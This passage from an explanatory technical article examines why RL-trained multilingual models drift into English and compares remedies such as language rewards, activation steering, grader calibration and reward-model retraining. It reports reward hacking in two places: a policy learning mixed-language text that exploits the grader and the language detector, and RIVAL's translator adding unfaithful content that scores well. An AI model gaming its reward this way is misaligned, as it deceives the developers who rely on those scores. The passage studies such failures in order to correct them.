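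The low average drop reported by Dobler and colleagues also leaves out some of the hardest cases. They rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where a model already used that language at least occasionally, and they compared only the models in which both bonuses had worked. They also ran each combination only once. Some drops were much larger than the average. With Gemma 3 1B, English reasoning scored at least ten points higher on easier mathematics problems in several languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili. The drop of about 8 points in the Ukrainian run is therefore plausible for a small model in a lower-resource language.

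Training can also make a model worse at tasks it was not trained on. After training with a bonus for Swahili reasoning, Gemma 3 1B did much worse on easier mathematics than before, but it improved after training with a bonus for English reasoning. Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern with Bengali.

Other losses had little to do with the reasoning language. Three already post-trained Qwen3 models lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics in their training language, even with a bonus for English reasoning. Training on English prompts mostly avoided these losses.

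### Steering a finished model

Developers can also change a model's internal activations while it writes. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, gave small models the same sentences in two languages. They then found the direction v in which the activations varied most, which should mainly reflect the language. During writing, they replaced each activation h in the last two layers with

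h + s((h − h̄) · v)v

where h̄ is the average activation. Setting s to −1 would remove the language component. The best values for Llama-3.2-1B were between −3.5 and −5, which push the activation past the average and towards the other language.

The researchers tested this on English text that switched to another language midway. Steering reduced a measure of code-switching in the model's continuations by 63% to 99%, but small changes in s could make the model repeat itself. The researchers did not test whether steering affects accuracy on other tasks, and they steered only towards English, whereas most drifting models need steering away from it.

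### Correcting the grader

A language check does not correct a grader that scores languages differently. Per-language calibration tries to do so by adjusting each score r for the language L of the response:

adjusted score = (r − μ_L) / σ_L

Here μ_L and σ_L are the average and standard deviation of the grader's scores in that language. Developers should estimate them from the same content in every language. If they used a model's ordinary answers instead, the adjustment would also hide real differences in quality, and a typical Hindi answer would score as well as a typical English one even if it were worse.

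Calibration does not reward answering in the requested language either. An average English answer to a Hindi question would get the same adjusted score as an average Hindi answer, so the reward would still need a language check.

The adjustment can also fail on mixed text. Suppose a grader's average score is 3 in English and 5 in Hindi, with the same standard deviation. A mixed response that scores 5 would be average if the detector labelled it Hindi, but two points above average if the detector labelled it English. A policy could learn to write mixtures that the grader scores highly and the detector labels as English.

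A grader can also become unreliable as the policy changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's subtitle translations to a weaker model's, and it did so 99.5% of the time. When they used GRPO to train the weaker model against this reward model, the weaker model learned to add content that was not in the source but scored well. The reward model had seen only translations produced before this training.

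Their solution alternates between training the translator and retraining the reward model on the translator's latest output. This was unstable when they trained the reward model only on preferences, so they also trained it to predict BLEU scores. They report better translations but did not study language switching. If GPT-4o's translations were always in the requested language, the updated reward model could learn to reject the wrong language, but only after the translator had begun to use it.

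### Matching remedies to causes

Many of these remedies keep the policy from switching languages but don't improve its reasoning in the requested language. The table also includes remedies described earlier: WALAR's language gate, MO-GRPO's separate scaling of rewards, distillation from an earlier model, added English prompts and DIBJudge.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
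| Language-consistency reward or gate, including WALAR's | No language check | Often lowers accuracy; mixed text can pass the detector |
| MO-GRPO's separate scaling | No language check, but only indirectly | Reduces the gain from exploiting the gap without closing it |
| Lower temperature, lower top-p or resampling | None directly; leaves fewer English responses to reinforce | Less exploration, and English still earns more |
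| Training on several languages, including added English prompts | None directly; may teach the model to match the prompt | Lower accuracy in the Ukrainian test |
| Progressive code-switching | Ability gap and no language check | Needs translated solutions; tested only up to 8 billion parameters |
| Hints in the target language, with a language reward | Ability gap and no language check | Needs solutions from another model; small gains for some models |
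| Longer training with a bonus for the prompt's language | Ability gap and no language check | Can damage abilities outside the training tasks |
| Distillation from an earlier model | None directly; restores earlier behaviour | Needs a good saved model and can copy its faults |
| Steering during writing | None directly; changes only the output | Repetition; tested only towards English |
| Per-language calibration | Biased grader | Depends on language identification |
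| DIBJudge | Biased grader that favours translationese | Helps least in low-resource languages |
| Regular updates to the reward model | Grader that becomes unreliable during training | Can be unstable; not tested on language switching |
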